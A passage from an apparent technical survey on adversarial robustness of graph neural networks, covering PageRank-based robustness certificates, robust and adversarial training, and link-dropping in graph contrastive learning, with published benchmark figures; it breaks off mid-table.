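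Once no node can lower its average, no other permitted graph can give any node a lower value. Suppose one did, with values V′, and let s > 0 be the largest shortfall of V′ below V at any node. The shortfall at that node is at most 1 − α times an average of the shortfalls at its new neighbours. None of those exceeds s, so s would be at most (1 − α)s, which is impossible for positive s.

Bojchevski and Günnemann show that, for a fixed α, the number of rounds doesn't grow with the graph and the method runs in polynomial time. With up to 10,000 changeable links, it took a few rounds and a few seconds. The procedure doesn't depend on the target node, so the same altered graph is the worst one for every node with that pair of classes. Cora ML has seven classes, so 42 runs certify the whole graph.

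For one-way links, the result is also exact: if the worst-case margin is negative, the procedure has found an attack that works. An attacker on an undirected graph has fewer options because they have to change both directions of a link at once. A positive margin still guarantees safety against this attacker if the limits count the change at both ends, but a negative margin may not mean that a working attack exists.

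### A limit on the total number of changes

This method doesn't work when the total number of changes is limited, because each change the attacker makes at one node leaves fewer for the others. The attacker's best choice of changes also depends on which node is the target. The problem now includes choosing the best k links to a page, which is hard, so Bojchevski and Günnemann compute a lower bound on the margin instead.

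The method first gives each changeable link its own extra node with two settings. If the link is on, the walker continues to the far end. If it is off, the walker goes back, and a negative reward cancels what the attacker would earn from the repeat visit. The attacker now makes a yes-or-no choice for each link instead of choosing among all possible sets of links. The problem becomes a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently.

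Counting the changes is harder, because each changed link should use one unit of budget however often the walker follows it, and a linear program can't express this. The relaxation instead counts each changed link as a fraction of a unit, equal to the number of visits to the link's starting node divided by the most visits that any permitted attack could cause there. A change at a node with a tenth of its maximum visits then uses only a tenth of a unit.

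This makes the imaginary attacker at least as strong as the real one. If the margin is still positive, the prediction is safe. If it is negative, the prediction may or may not be safe, but the defender can apply the suggested changes and see whether the prediction flips. In tests where the attacker could only delete links, adding a total limit increased the number of certified nodes.

### How many predictions are safe

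Bojchevski and Günnemann varied the attack strength s, letting the attacker change up to d − 11 + s links at a node with d links, or none if this number is negative. They allowed more changes at well-connected nodes because these tend to be harder to attack. The share of predictions proven safe fell as s rose, and it was much higher when the attacker could only delete links. PPNP was considerably more robust than label propagation, which doesn't use node features.

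In *Adversarial Immunization for Certifiable Robustness on Graphs*, Tao, Shen and colleagues (2020) used the same certificate and model to compute the exact share of nodes certified as robust. Their attacker could add or delete up to d − 6 links at each node (s = 5). The method certified 48.1% of nodes on Citeseer, 27.3% on a part of the Reddit network, and 13.1% on Cora ML.

These figures describe an unusual attacker. The attacker cannot change the links of a node that has six or fewer, so the certificate for a paper with two citations does not cover an attack that adds a third. But the attacker can change 94 links at a hub with 100, and can do so at every hub in the graph at once. Most real attacks on a single paper would instead change a few links at the paper itself.

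The attacker also can't delete links in a spanning tree, a minimal set of links that keeps the graph connected. Bojchevski and Günnemann fixed these links to simplify the mathematics, and Tao and colleagues kept the rule. On Citeseer, the tree contains 2,109 of 3,668 links, so 57% are safe from deletion. On Tao and colleagues' version of Cora ML, it contains 35%. Papers there also have more links on average, 5.7 compared with 3.5, so more links are open to attack. Both differences probably contribute to the much lower share of predictions proved safe on Cora ML.

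Accuracy under a single attack may stay above the certified share, because the certificate uses a separate worst-case graph for each pair of classes, while an attacker has to choose one. In *Graph Adversarial Immunization for Certifiable Robustness* (Tao, Cao and colleagues, 2023), a graph built from the certificate's worst cases, with the same limit of d − 6 changes, lowered accuracy on Cora ML from 84.8% to 74.4%.

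The certified share also depends on α. Bojchevski and Günnemann found that a higher teleport probability made predictions much more robust and reduced accuracy by at most 0.5% at any value they tried. (Their paper uses α for the damping factor, so its advice to lower α means raising it here.) A higher α keeps more weight on the target itself, and false links can't redirect that weight. In the example with two changes, any α above 1/3 makes the margin positive. At α = 0.5, the target's own weight rises to 67% and the margin to 0.17. Raising α only helps when the target's features already point to the right class.

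Nodes were also safer when more of the nodes within two links shared their class. These safer nodes start with a larger margin, so the attacker has to redirect more of the walk to overcome it.

### Training for a larger margin

The same calculation can guide training. Bojchevski and Günnemann tried two versions. The first, robust cross-entropy, computes the usual training loss from the worst-case margins instead of the ordinary scores. The second keeps the usual loss and adds a hinge penalty whenever a worst-case margin falls below a chosen value.

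Once policy iteration has found the worst graph, the margin is a sum of the network's scores, weighted by the PageRank scores on that graph. Training treats these weights as constants while it updates the network, then computes new ones, so neither version has to differentiate through the search for the worst graph.

When the attacker could only delete links, robust training increased the share of certified nodes by around 13% at the attack strength used in training. On Citeseer, it also raised the F1 score, a measure of classification quality, from 0.70 to 0.72 with robust cross-entropy and to 0.73 with the hinge penalty. However, Tao and colleagues found that both versions of robust training lowered accuracy on all three of their clean graphs.

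| Results from Tao and colleagues (%) | Citeseer | Cora ML | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified, ordinary training | 48.1 | 13.1 | 27.3 |
| Certified, robust cross-entropy | 54.4 | 13.4 | 38.3 |
| Certified, hinge penalty | 52.5 | 16.0 | 37.5 |
| Clean accuracy, ordinary training | 74.5 | 83.7 | 90.5 |
| Clean accuracy, robust cross-entropy | 73.6 | 82.0 | 86.7 |
| Clean accuracy, hinge penalty | 71.9 | 80.9 | 86.3 |

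On Reddit, robust training certified about ten more nodes in every hundred and lowered accuracy by about four points. On Cora ML, it certified at most three more in every hundred and lowered accuracy by about as much. The 2023 paper reports larger losses on Cora ML, where clean accuracy fell from 84.8% to 77.5% with robust cross-entropy and to 80.2% with the hinge penalty. On the graph built from the worst cases, these two models reached 46% and 52%, compared with 74.4% for the model with ordinary training. The improvement in clean accuracy on Citeseer in 2019 therefore looks like an exception.

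### When some changes cost more than others

Bojchevski and Günnemann treat adding a link and deleting one as equal changes, but an attacker may find one much easier than the other. For instance, anyone can cite a paper, but few people can remove someone else's citation. Schuchardt, Scholten and Günnemann (2023), in *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks*, extended the certificate to allow different weights for added and deleted links.

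When changes use different amounts of the budget, only the choice at each node in policy iteration has to change. If all changes used the same amount, the attacker would take those with the largest gains. With different amounts, the attacker has to solve a knapsack problem, which means finding the set with the largest total gain that fits the budget. Suppose the budget is 4, an addition uses 4 and a deletion uses 1. Four deletions with gains of 1.5 each are then better for the attacker than one addition with a gain of 5.5. Dynamic programming solves these small problems exactly. For a limit on the total across all nodes, the amounts become weights on the changes in the relaxed problem.

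Schuchardt and colleagues measured certified accuracy, the share of nodes whose predictions are both correct and provably safe. Counting each added link as four changes instead of one towards the attacker's limit almost tripled certified accuracy in some cases. Doing the same for deleted links raised it by at most 2.9 percentage points on Citeseer. Either change weakens the attacker, so some improvement was certain, but the difference suggests that added links cause most of the damage.

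A defender who can block a change altogether in effect gives it an infinite cost. Tao and colleagues looked for the links most worth protecting in this way. When the attacker could only delete links, protecting 5% of them increased the number of certified nodes by 12% on Citeseer, 42% on Cora ML and 65% on Reddit. The chosen links tended to have high edge betweenness, and protecting the links with the highest betweenness worked better than the other simple rules. On Cora ML, about 40% of the chosen links joined papers of different classes, compared with 20% of all links. Defenders can therefore use centrality to help decide which links to protect, even if they can't use it to identify false ones.

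Protection is less practical against an attacker who can also add links. Tao and colleagues doubled the share of predictions certified safe on Cora ML to 26.4%, but had to protect 1% of all pairs of papers. That is at least 39,000 pairs in a graph with fewer than 8,000 links.

### Certificates for other models and for poisoned graphs

The PageRank certificate assumes that features and trained weights stay fixed, so it covers evasion but not poisoning. If a model trains on an altered graph, its network learns different weights, g changes, and the proof no longer applies. Label propagation is an exception because it has no weights to train. As long as the known labels and α stay the same, the timing of the attacker's changes to the links doesn't matter.

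The proof also requires the model's output to be linear in PageRank. An ordinary GCN doesn't meet this condition because it applies a nonlinear function σ between layers, and neither does Soft-Median-GDC, because its median depends on which neighbours are present. Models that learn their propagation weights may not follow a PageRank walk.

Randomised smoothing works with any model. The defender runs the model on many randomly altered copies of the graph and takes a majority vote. Two similar graphs produce many of the same altered copies, so a clear majority on one limits how far the vote can shift on the other. The guarantee holds only with high probability, and the random changes can be drastic. In one experiment, Schuchardt and colleagues deleted each link with probability 0.8. Work on exact methods for GNNs continues, for example in *Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental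 Constraint Solving* (2025).

*Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues, 2024) certifies GNNs with very wide layers, including some based on PageRank, against poisoning. The certificates cover changes to node features but not to links.

*Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (Gosch, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a certificate for poisoned links that doesn't depend on PageRank. The method divides the links into k groups, trains a separate model on each, and takes a vote among the models. The features of the two linked nodes determine a link's group, so adding or deleting one link affects only one model. At worst, that model switches its vote from the winning class to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by two. If 500 of 800 models vote for one class and 200 for the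 next, adding or deleting fewer than 150 links can't change the result.

Each model receives very few links, which limits its accuracy. With more than 50 groups on Cora ML, hardly any nodes within a group remain connected, and the models do no better than a network that ignores links. A certificate is useless if it guarantees lower accuracy than that network achieves, and Gosch and colleagues found this problem in an earlier poisoning certificate from 2025.

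Their remedy is to train a first GNN on each sparse group, add links between nodes it confidently places in the same class, and train a second GNN on the denser graph. This raised clean accuracy to about 76%, with similar results for GCNs and APPNP, and gave certified accuracies higher than the accuracy of the network without links. The added links rely on homophily, and predicting them takes too much computation on a graph as large as ogbn-arxiv.

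## Dropping unimportant links in contrastive learning

Importance scores can also guide a model's training without removing any links from the graph it finally uses. Graph contrastive learning suits this approach because it trains a model on randomly damaged copies of a graph.

The contrastive training needs no class labels. Each step makes two altered copies of the graph, usually by deleting some links and setting some features to zero. One GNN, often a two-layer GCN, computes a representation of every node in both copies. Training makes the two representations of the same node more similar and those of different nodes less similar. After this training, the GNN stays fixed, and a simple classifier learns from some labelled nodes to predict classes from the representations.

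For node i in one copy, the training loss is

−log( exp(c(i, i′)/τ) / [exp(c(i, i′)/τ) + Σ exp(c(i, k)/τ)] ).

Here i′ is the same node as i in the other copy, and the sum runs over all other nodes k in both copies. The function c is the cosine similarity of two representations after a small extra network transforms them, and τ controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss. In a graph with three nodes, the sum has four terms. If τ = 0.5 and c is 0.9 for the matching pair and 0.1 for each of the other four pairs, the fraction is 0.55. If damage to one copy lowers the matching similarity to 0.5, the fraction falls to 0.36 and the loss rises. The model therefore learns representations that change little when links and features are missing, so the choice of what to delete matters.

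### How GCA decides what to drop

An early method of this kind, GRACE, drops every link with the same probability. *Graph Contrastive Learning with Adaptive Augmentation* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2021) argues that this removes influential links too often. Its method, GCA, is more likely to drop links between less central nodes.

GCA gives a link between u and v the average centrality of its two ends and takes the logarithm, so that a few enormous hubs don't dominate the scale:

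s(u, v) = log( (φ(u) + φ(v)) / 2 ),

where φ is the chosen centrality. (For one-way links it uses only the node that the link points to.) It then drops the link with probability

p(u, v) = min( p₀ · (s_max − s(u, v)) / (s_max − s_mean), 0.7 ).

The highest-scoring link always stays, and a link with an average score is dropped with probability p₀. Zhu and colleagues set p₀ separately for the two copies of the graph. They cap the drop probability at 0.7 so that the copies don't lose nearly all their low-scoring links.

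Suppose φ is degree, the highest-scoring link joins two hubs with 100 links each, and s_mean is log 10. Suppose also that p₀ is 0.3 for the first copy and 0.5 for the second, the values Zhu and colleagues used on one of their graphs.

| Link | Average degree of its ends | Dropped from copy 1 | Dropped from copy 2 | Kept in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between a 100-link hub and a two-link node | 51 | 9% | 15% | 78% |
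| Between two two-link nodes | 2 | 51% | 70% (capped from 85%) | 15% |

One well-connected end is enough to protect a link, because GCA averages the centralities of the two ends before taking the logarithm. If it averaged the logarithms instead, the first copy would lose the link between the hub and the two-link node 25% of the time.

GCA treats features the same way. A feature counts as important if it often occurs in central nodes, and GCA is more likely to set the other features to zero. It computes all the scores once, from the original graph, so they add little training time.

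Zhu and colleagues tried degree, eigenvector centrality and PageRank with α = 0.15. Multiplying every centrality by the same number leaves the dropping probabilities unchanged, so PageRank can change them only where it isn't proportional to degree. In the example, if nodes have eight links on average and an average-scoring link joins two ten-link nodes, PageRank leaves the first copy's lower probability at about 9% and reduces the higher one from 51% to about 47%.

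### Small gains on clean graphs

Zhu and colleagues tested GCA on five networks without attacking any of them: one of Wikipedia articles, two of Amazon products that customers buy together, and two of researchers who write papers together.

| Accuracy on clean graphs (%) | Wiki-CS | Amazon-Computers | Amazon-Photo | Coauthor-CS | Coauthor-Physics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform dropping | 78.19 | 86.25 | 92.15 | 92.93 | 95.26 |
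| Degree, links only | 78.25 | 87.66 | 92.23 | 93.02 | 95.54 |
| Degree, links and features | 78.30 | 87.85 | 92.49 | 93.10 | 95.68 |
| PageRank, links and features | 78.35 | 87.80 | 92.53 | 93.06 | 95.72 |
| Eigenvector, links and features | 78.23 | 87.54 | 92.24 | 92.95 | 95.73 |
| GCN trained with labels | 77.19 | 86.51 | 92.42 | 93.03 | 95.65 |

Choosing links by degree added 1.4 points on Amazon-Computers and less than 0.3 on each of the other graphs. The results for degree and PageRank never differed by more than 0.05 points, as one would expect given how similar the two measures are on undirected graphs.

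GCA's one sizeable gain over GRACE, on Amazon-Computers, shrank to 0.4 points for its best variant when Feng, Jing and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison in *Adversarial Graph Contrastive Learning with Information Regularization*. On Cora, all three GCA variants did worse than GRACE, which reached 83.40%.

The choice of centrality mattered more on Citeseer, where degree and PageRank both reached about 72%, compared with 69.47% for GRACE and 67.07% for eigenvector centrality. This is probably because Citeseer consists of many disconnected pieces. Eigenvector centrality is close to zero outside the dominant piece, and the logarithm turns those values into very large negative scores. These scores lower s_mean so much that GCA keeps almost every link in the dominant piece and drops up to 70% of the links elsewhere. PageRank avoids the problem because its random jump gives every node some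 score.

### What the dropping should resist

GCA's rule looks well suited to attacks designed for an ordinary contrastive model. In, Yoon and Park (2023), in *Similarity Preserving Adversarial Graph Contrastive Learning*, worked out which added links disturb such a model most. In a one-layer GCN without the σ step, a new link between i and k adds

W · x(k) / √((d(i) + 1)(d(k) + 1))

to the representation of i, where x(k) holds the features of k and d is the degree before the attack. The disturbance is therefore largest when both nodes have few links and their features differ. GCA drops links between such nodes most often.

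GCA is much less likely to drop a false link if it leads to a hub. Suppose a target has two links and the attacker adds a third, with the same settings as before. If the false neighbour ends up with two links, GCA drops the false link from the first copy 48% of the time and from the second 70% of the time. If the false neighbour is a hub with 100 links, the figures are 9% and 14%, so the false link stays in most copies.

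In a GCN, the drawback of linking to a hub is that the hub has a weight of only 0.05 in the target's sum, compared with 0.29 for a neighbour with two links. Even after allowing for how often GCA drops each link, the two-link neighbour has two to three times as much influence as the hub in the training copies. An attacker who knows about GCA might therefore do best with neighbours of middling degree.

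The method drops links only during training. The model computes its final representations from the whole graph, including every false link. Training also can't make a GCN give less weight to links between minor nodes, because it changes only the matrix W and not the link weights. It can adjust W to rely on features that a node shares with most of its neighbours, since these survive when a few links disappear. That should help when genuine links are missing, but a false neighbour with strong features of another class still enters the average.

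The timing of the attack should matter too, because GCA's copies lose links and never gain any. If an attacker adds a false link before training (poisoning), the model trains on the target both with and without that link. If the attacker adds it after training (evasion), the model has not trained on the target with that link. GCA might therefore offer some protection against poisoning, especially when the false links join minor nodes, but very little against evasion.

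### GCA on poisoned graphs

Feng and colleagues tested GCA against poisoning as a baseline for their method, ARIEL, which uses an attack to make one of the training copies. At each step, ARIEL takes a random 500-node piece of the graph and makes two ordinary copies of it. It then uses PGD to build a third copy, changing up to 10% of the links and altering the features to maximise the contrastive loss against the first copy. The model trains on all three. An extra penalty applies when the two ordinary copies resemble each other more than they resemble the original, and training sometimes failed without it.

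For the test, Feng and colleagues first cut graphs with more than 5,000 nodes down to 5,000. They then set 20% of the features to zero and used Metattack to change 20% of the links. For GCA, they used whichever centrality measure had worked best on each clean graph, so the results don't compare the three measures under attack.

| Accuracy under Metattack (%) | Cora | Citeseer | Amazon-Computers | Amazon-Photo | Coauthor-CS | Coauthor-Physics |
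|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN trained with labels | 80.03 | 62.98 | 84.10 | 91.72 | 80.32 | 87.47 |
| GRACE (uniform dropping) | 78.55 | 63.17 | 84.74 | 91.26 | 80.61 | 85.71 |
| GCA | 76.79 | 64.89 | 85.05 | 91.71 | 82.72 | 89.00 |
| ARIEL | 80.33 | 69.13 | 88.61 | 92.99 | 84.43 | 89.09 |

Feng and colleagues concluded that GCA makes GRACE slightly more robust, but their results on the two graphs they attacked in full don't support this. On Cora, GCA lost 5.8 points of accuracy under attack and GRACE lost 4.9. On Citeseer, GCA lost 7.3 and GRACE lost 6.3, so GCA's lead on the attacked Citeseer graph comes from its higher accuracy on the clean one.

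GCA did better on the two co-authorship graphs, where it beat GRACE by 2.1 and 3.3 points, although the two methods were almost equal on the full clean graphs. This is the best evidence that the dropping rule helps against poisoning. But the gain could also come from how GCA treats features, since the test removed a fifth of them, and there are no clean results for the smaller graphs.

The attack was also surprisingly weak. The GCN lost only about four points of accuracy on Cora, whereas the same budget reduced a GCN's accuracy to 49% and 60% in the two Jin groups' experiments. One possible reason is that Metattack bases its changes on one set of known labels, while Feng and colleagues averaged their results over 20 random choices of training nodes.

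Two older methods did better on Cora than either GCA or ARIEL. Deep Graph Infomax (DGI), which reached 80.84% accuracy, shuffles the features among the nodes and trains a GNN to tell the real graph from the shuffled one, using a summary of the whole graph. MVGRL extends DGI with a second version of the graph, made with Klicpera and colleagues' diffusion technique, and reached 80.90%. Diffusion therefore made almost no difference to accuracy under this attack.

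In and colleagues found that ARIEL's training on attacked copies makes a model worse at giving similar representations to nodes with similar features. The attack tends to link dissimilar nodes, and training then pulls the representations from the attacked copy towards those from the clean one. Similar features are one of the better clues that a link is genuine, so the model becomes more robust but loses useful information.

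### Dropping the important links instead

Li, Wang and colleagues argued for the opposite rule in *Towards Effective and Robust Graph Contrastive Learning with Graph Autoencoding*. Their method, AEGCL, drops important links more often, to force the model to find information elsewhere. Most nodes in real graphs have few links, so the researchers expected GCA's dropping to differ little from random dropping. They also worried that GCA's dropping makes the model concentrate on a few hubs.

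AEGCL also measures importance differently. It scores a link by the number of triangles it belongs to, plus one, so a link whose ends share three neighbours scores 4. (A small recurring pattern such as a triangle is called a motif, hence "motif centrality".)

On Cora, GCA reached 78.1% accuracy. Reversing its rule, so that it dropped important links instead of unimportant ones, raised this to 79.4%. Measuring importance by triangles instead of degree raised it to 80.1%, and making both changes raised it to 80.7%. On six other graphs, however, reversing the rule changed GCA's accuracy by between −0.02 and +0.35 points, mostly less than the variation between runs. If dropping important links works as well as dropping unimportant ones, the centrality score can't be contributing much on clean graphs.

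The reversed rule looks like a worse defence than GCA's. AEGCL most often removes links between nodes that share many neighbours. These links are more likely to be genuine, so its copies of the graph should contain a higher proportion of false links than the original.

Yet AEGCL was more robust than GCA when Li and colleagues attacked both with Nettack. They targeted 500 nodes of Amazon-Photo after training the models, making one change for each node.

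| Accuracy on Amazon-Photo (%) | No attack | One link changed |
|---|---|---|
| GCN trained with labels | 92.2 | 65.4 |
| GCA | 91.6 | 66.4 |
| AEGCL | 92.7 | 73.8 |
| AEGCL without its feature graph | 92.0 | 75.2 |
| AEGCL without its topology graph | 91.6 | 64.8 |

The last two rows show that AEGCL's gain came from its topology graph, not from its rule for dropping links. The topology graph links nodes that random walks place close together. AEGCL builds it alongside the damaged copies and a feature graph, which links nodes with similar features. It then trains extra networks on the topology and feature graphs to reconstruct the original features and links. Without the topology graph, AEGCL did no better than GCA, even though it still dropped links by triangle count.

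GCA's one-point lead over the GCN is too small to distinguish from chance, because with 500 targets each figure has a sampling error of about two points. This fits the expectation that GCA does little against links added after training.

### Random noise and chosen links

Guerranti, Yi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Graph Contrastive Learning Methods*, criticised earlier tests, including Li and colleagues' work, for relying on random noise or transfer attacks, and ran adaptive attacks instead. After training a contrastive model and its classifier, they held both fixed and followed the gradient from the final prediction back to the links. The attacker could change 5% of the links, using PR-BCD or its greedy version. For comparison, they made the same number of changes at random.

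For node classification, they covered GCA, DGI and GraphCL, which makes its copies using several kinds of random change. They did not cover GRACE, ARIEL or AEGCL, and did not report which centrality their version of GCA used.

| Accuracy with 5% of links changed (%) | Clean | Random changes | Strongest adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, GCN | 77.57 | 76.55 | 59.35 |
| Cora, GCA | 79.07 | 78.30 | 61.63 |
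| Cora, DGI | 83.24 | 82.65 | 75.69 |
| Citeseer, GCN | 63.99 | 62.65 | 47.69 |
| Citeseer, GCA | 60.14 | 59.21 | 43.61 |
| Citeseer, DGI | 72.91 | 72.64 | 67.46 |
| PubMed, GCN | 75.31 | 74.34 | 57.01 |
| PubMed, GCA | 78.62 | 76.09 | 56.77 |
| PubMed, DGI | 81.46 | 80.72 | 77.12 |

GCA lost less than one point on Cora and Citeseer and 2.5 on PubMed when links were changed at random. When an attacker chose the same number of changes, it lost 17, 17 and 22 points respectively. A random false link usually reaches a node whose prediction is far from the boundary between two classes, while an attacker can concentrate on nodes close to it. The undefended GCN also performed well under random changes, so testing with random noise at this level hardly distinguishes robust models from fragile ones.

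Under the adaptive attack, GCA lost 22% of its clean accuracy on Cora, compared with 24% for the GCN. GCA lost 28% on both Citeseer and PubMed, where the GCN lost 25% and 24% respectively. Training on copies with fewer unimportant links therefore gave no consistent protection against links chosen after training. Guerranti and colleagues left out GRACE, which drops links uniformly, so we can't tell from their results whether centrality-based dropping is better or worse than uniform dropping under such an attack. They also used each method's published settings without tuning. GCA's clean accuracy on Citeseer was far below what Feng and colleagues achieved with more training labels, so a better-tuned version might lose less accuracy under attack.

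DGI was much more robust than the others without using importance scores. Guerranti and colleagues suggest that this is because DGI learns to distinguish a corrupted graph from the original, whereas GCA and GraphCL learn to treat altered copies as the same. DGI's GNN also had only one layer, which limits how far a false link's effect can spread. The single layer can't be the whole explanation, because GraphCL also had one and lost 24% of its accuracy on Cora. A better attack on DGI may also exist.

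Learning which links to drop was no safer. AD-GCL, a method for classifying whole graphs, trains a second network to drop the links whose removal makes the contrastive task hardest. On a collection of protein graphs, the strongest attack reduced its accuracy from 73.7% to 26.3%, while a GCN's fell only from 74.0% to 68.0%. On a second protein collection, AD-GCL did better than the GCN, at 29.2% against 8.6%.

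Feng and colleagues randomly deleted links and features from two Amazon graphs in 60 small steps. When 16% of each remained, the average similarity between a node's original and new representations had fallen below 0.2. They took this as a sign that contrastive models are vulnerable to attack. But an attacker with a small budget changes few links and mostly adds them, so sensitivity to losing most of a graph is a separate weakness.

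*Edge Self-Adversarial Augmentation Enhances Graph Contrastive Learning Against Neighborhood Inconsistency* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, AAAI 2026) presents EDA-GCL, which also learns how to divide the links between two copies of the graph. For each link, a small network computes one weight in each direction from the representations of the two nodes. The link is included in only one copy, determined by which weight is larger. The small network is trained to increase the differences between linked nodes, while the main GNN is trained to give each node similar representations in both copies. Because EDA-GCL only considers existing links, making its copies of PubMed took about 0.5 seconds per training round, compared with 28 seconds for ARIEL.

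Chen and colleagues measured both kinds of robustness. They added random links equal to 20% to 100% of the original number, and separately used graphs that other researchers had altered with Metattack. They tested both kinds of change before and after training, and in each case EDA-GCL was more accurate than ARIEL and the method by In and colleagues. The random-noise test is much harsher than the one by Guerranti and colleagues, but it involves no attacker. The Metattack changes were chosen to do harm, but without taking EDA-GCL into account. Making those changes after training makes the test even easier, since Metattack does most of its harm by disrupting training. An adaptive evasion test would be straightforward, because only an ordinary GNN and a classifier remain after training, and Guerranti and colleagues' attack could run on them unchanged.

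## Learned PageRank weights and the cost in clean accuracy

GCA changes which links a model sees during training but leaves the GNN's averaging formula unchanged. Generalised PageRank makes the averaging trainable. Chien, Peng and colleagues designed the best-known model of this kind, GPRGNN, for ordinary accuracy rather than defence (*Adaptive Universal Generalized PageRank Graph Neural Network*, 2020).

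### Learning the weight of each walk length

Like APPNP, GPRGNN first runs a neural network on each node's features, which gives a table of class scores H. It then computes

Z = Σ γₖ · Âᵏ · H,

where the sum runs from k = 0 to K and each multiplication by the normalised adjacency matrix Â carries the scores one link further. Personalised PageRank fixes the weights at

γₖ = α(1 − α)ᵏ.

APPNP stops after K propagation steps and gives the last step all the remaining weight, (1 − α)ᴷ. With α = 0.1 and K = 10, a node's own scores get a weight of 0.10, scores propagated one step get 0.09, and scores propagated ten steps get 0.35. GPRGNN treats these eleven weights as parameters and trains them together with the neural network.

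The learned weights can be negative, which helps when linked nodes tend to belong to different classes. Suppose a node of class +1 has a weak score of 0.2 from its own features, and its four neighbours have scores of −1, −1, −1 and +1, which average −0.5. Weights of 0.5 for the node and 0.5 for its neighbours give −0.15, which predicts the wrong class, but changing the neighbours' weight to −0.5 gives 0.35 and corrects the prediction.

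Chien and colleagues proved that PageRank's positive weights always favour patterns that vary little between linked nodes, while weights with alternating signs do the opposite. For example, an infinite sum with γₖ = (−0.5)ᵏ multiplies an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1 by 0.67 and one with eigenvalue −0.5 by 1.33. Their model learned alternating weights on Texas, a small graph where most links join different classes. On Cora, where most links join papers on the same topic, it learned to rely on long walks.

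GPRGNN uses the same eleven weights for every node, so it can't single out a suspicious link as Jaccard-GCN or GNNGuard can. It can only change how much every node's prediction depends on neighbours at each distance. If every weight except γ₀ is zero, the model ignores all links.

### Tests that a model could pass from memory

In adversarial training, the defender attacks the model while it is still learning. Each training step searches for a harmful set of link changes within the budget, then adjusts the model to classify the altered graph correctly:

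min over θ of (max over permitted graphs G′ of the training loss of model θ on G′).

Xu and colleagues reported gains from this method in 2019, with the PGD attack. In *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks*, Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023) found a flaw in how Xu's group and later researchers had tested it. The model trained on the complete clean graph, including the test nodes but not their labels, and the attacker changed links only afterwards. A defender could therefore store the clean graph and use it in place of any later graph. Every attack would then fail, with no loss of clean accuracy, even though the model had not learned to resist attacks.

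Real models came close to this trick through self-training, in which a first model labels the unlabelled nodes on the clean graph and a second model trains on those predictions as if they were true labels. The unlabelled nodes included the test nodes, so the second model had already been trained on a clean-graph prediction for each test node. When Gosch and colleagues separated self-training from adversarial training for a GCN on Cora, most of the robustness came from self-training, and adversarial training alone sometimes did harm. GPRGNN, trained with both against a very strong attacker, kept almost constant accuracy however many links changed, because it had memorised which features went with which predicted label.

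To fix this, they kept the validation and test nodes out of the training graph and added them only for evaluation. This matters most for defences that train on the clean graph and then face an evasion attack. A poisoning test doesn't have the problem, because the defender never sees the clean graph.

### Training GPRGNN against attacks

Gosch and colleagues then repeated adversarial training under the stricter test, using adaptive attacks both to train the models and to evaluate them. One of these attacks, PR-BCD, limits only the total number of changes. They noticed that it often gave a node more false links than it had original ones, so the node's true class may no longer be clear from the graph.

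They therefore wrote a second attack, LR-BCD, which also limits the changes at each node to half its number of links, rounded down. After each gradient step, it considers the candidate changes from most to least promising and accepts each one only if the total budget and the budgets of both nodes allow it. It can make at most one change at a node with two or three links and none at a node with one link, though it can still harm that node by altering its neighbour's other links.

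The results for Citeseer compare fixed PageRank weights (APPNP) with learned ones (GPRGNN).

| Accuracy on Citeseer (%) | Clean | LR-BCD, 25% of links | PR-BCD, 25% of links |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 72.0 | 45.3 | 38.0 |
| APPNP | 72.2 | 48.3 | 40.2 |
| GPRGNN | 74.2 | 50.8 | 45.9 |
| Soft Median GDC | 72.9 | 61.5 | 52.6 |
| APPNP, trained against LR-BCD | 71.2 | 56.4 | 46.3 |
| GPRGNN, trained against LR-BCD | 73.7 | 70.1 | 60.9 |
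| GPRGNN, trained against PR-BCD | 72.6 | 68.5 | 64.3 |

Learning the PageRank weights helped only a little without adversarial training. When adversarial training was added, GPRGNN beat APPNP by about 14 points under both attacks. The two models differ only in that GPRGNN learns its PageRank weights, while APPNP keeps them fixed. GPRGNN also beat Soft Median GDC by more than eight points. Fixed PageRank weights limit how much a model can adapt during training.

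The change in the weights depended on the attacker. Training against LR-BCD kept the general preference for patterns that vary little between linked nodes, but also made the model use more of the other eigenvectors. Training against PR-BCD reversed the preference, and the weights on Citeseer resembled those that GPRGNN learns when a graph carries no information. On a small social network of karate club members, the model trained without per-node limits almost ignored the links. Such a model is very robust, but it loses most of the benefit of using a graph.

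Training against an attack with a sensible limit cost little clean accuracy on most of the other graphs.

| GPRGNN with LR-BCD (%) | Clean, ordinary training | Clean, adversarial training | Attacked, ordinary training | Attacked, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 81.8 | 82.4 | 61.7 | 70.0 |
| Cora ML | 83.5 | 83.3 | 57.0 | 74.4 |
| PubMed | 78.8 | 80.5 | 54.0 | 74.7 |
| WikiCS | 72.8 | 73.3 | 49.7 | 62.8 |
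| Artificial graph, low homophily | 86.5 | 85.5 | 59.6 | 67.0 |
| Squirrel, low homophily | 40.0 | 37.8 | 28.4 | 33.8 |

The attacked columns again use a budget of 25%. Counting Citeseer, clean accuracy rose on three graphs and fell on four, with an average change of −0.2 points. Training against PR-BCD lowered clean accuracy by 0.7 points on average. Each figure comes from only three random splits, and most of the changes are smaller than the measurement uncertainty.

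Liu, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks via Graph Subspace Energy Optimization*, reported that a modified form of adversarial training improves both clean accuracy and accuracy under attack. During training, they search for link changes that harm the model and also raise the sum of a chosen range of the adjacency matrix's singular values, because real attacks tend to raise that sum. On Citeseer, the method raised GPRGNN's clean accuracy from 59.6% to 72.9%, and its accuracy under the LR-BCD attack with a 25% budget from 45.1% to 67.9%.

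The clean gain is less impressive than it looks, because Gosch and colleagues had already reached 74.2% with an ordinary GPRGNN. Liu and colleagues had a weak baseline, which may be because they left out self-training in this comparison. APPNP had a normal baseline of 70.9%, and its clean gain was three points.

### What a filter costs on a clean graph

A fixed filter cannot adapt its weights, so its mistakes pass directly into the model's input. In their review, Jin and colleagues measured two filters under poisoning by Metattack.

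| Accuracy (%) | Cora, clean | Cora, 5% | Cora, 25% | Citeseer, clean | Citeseer, 5% | Citeseer, 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
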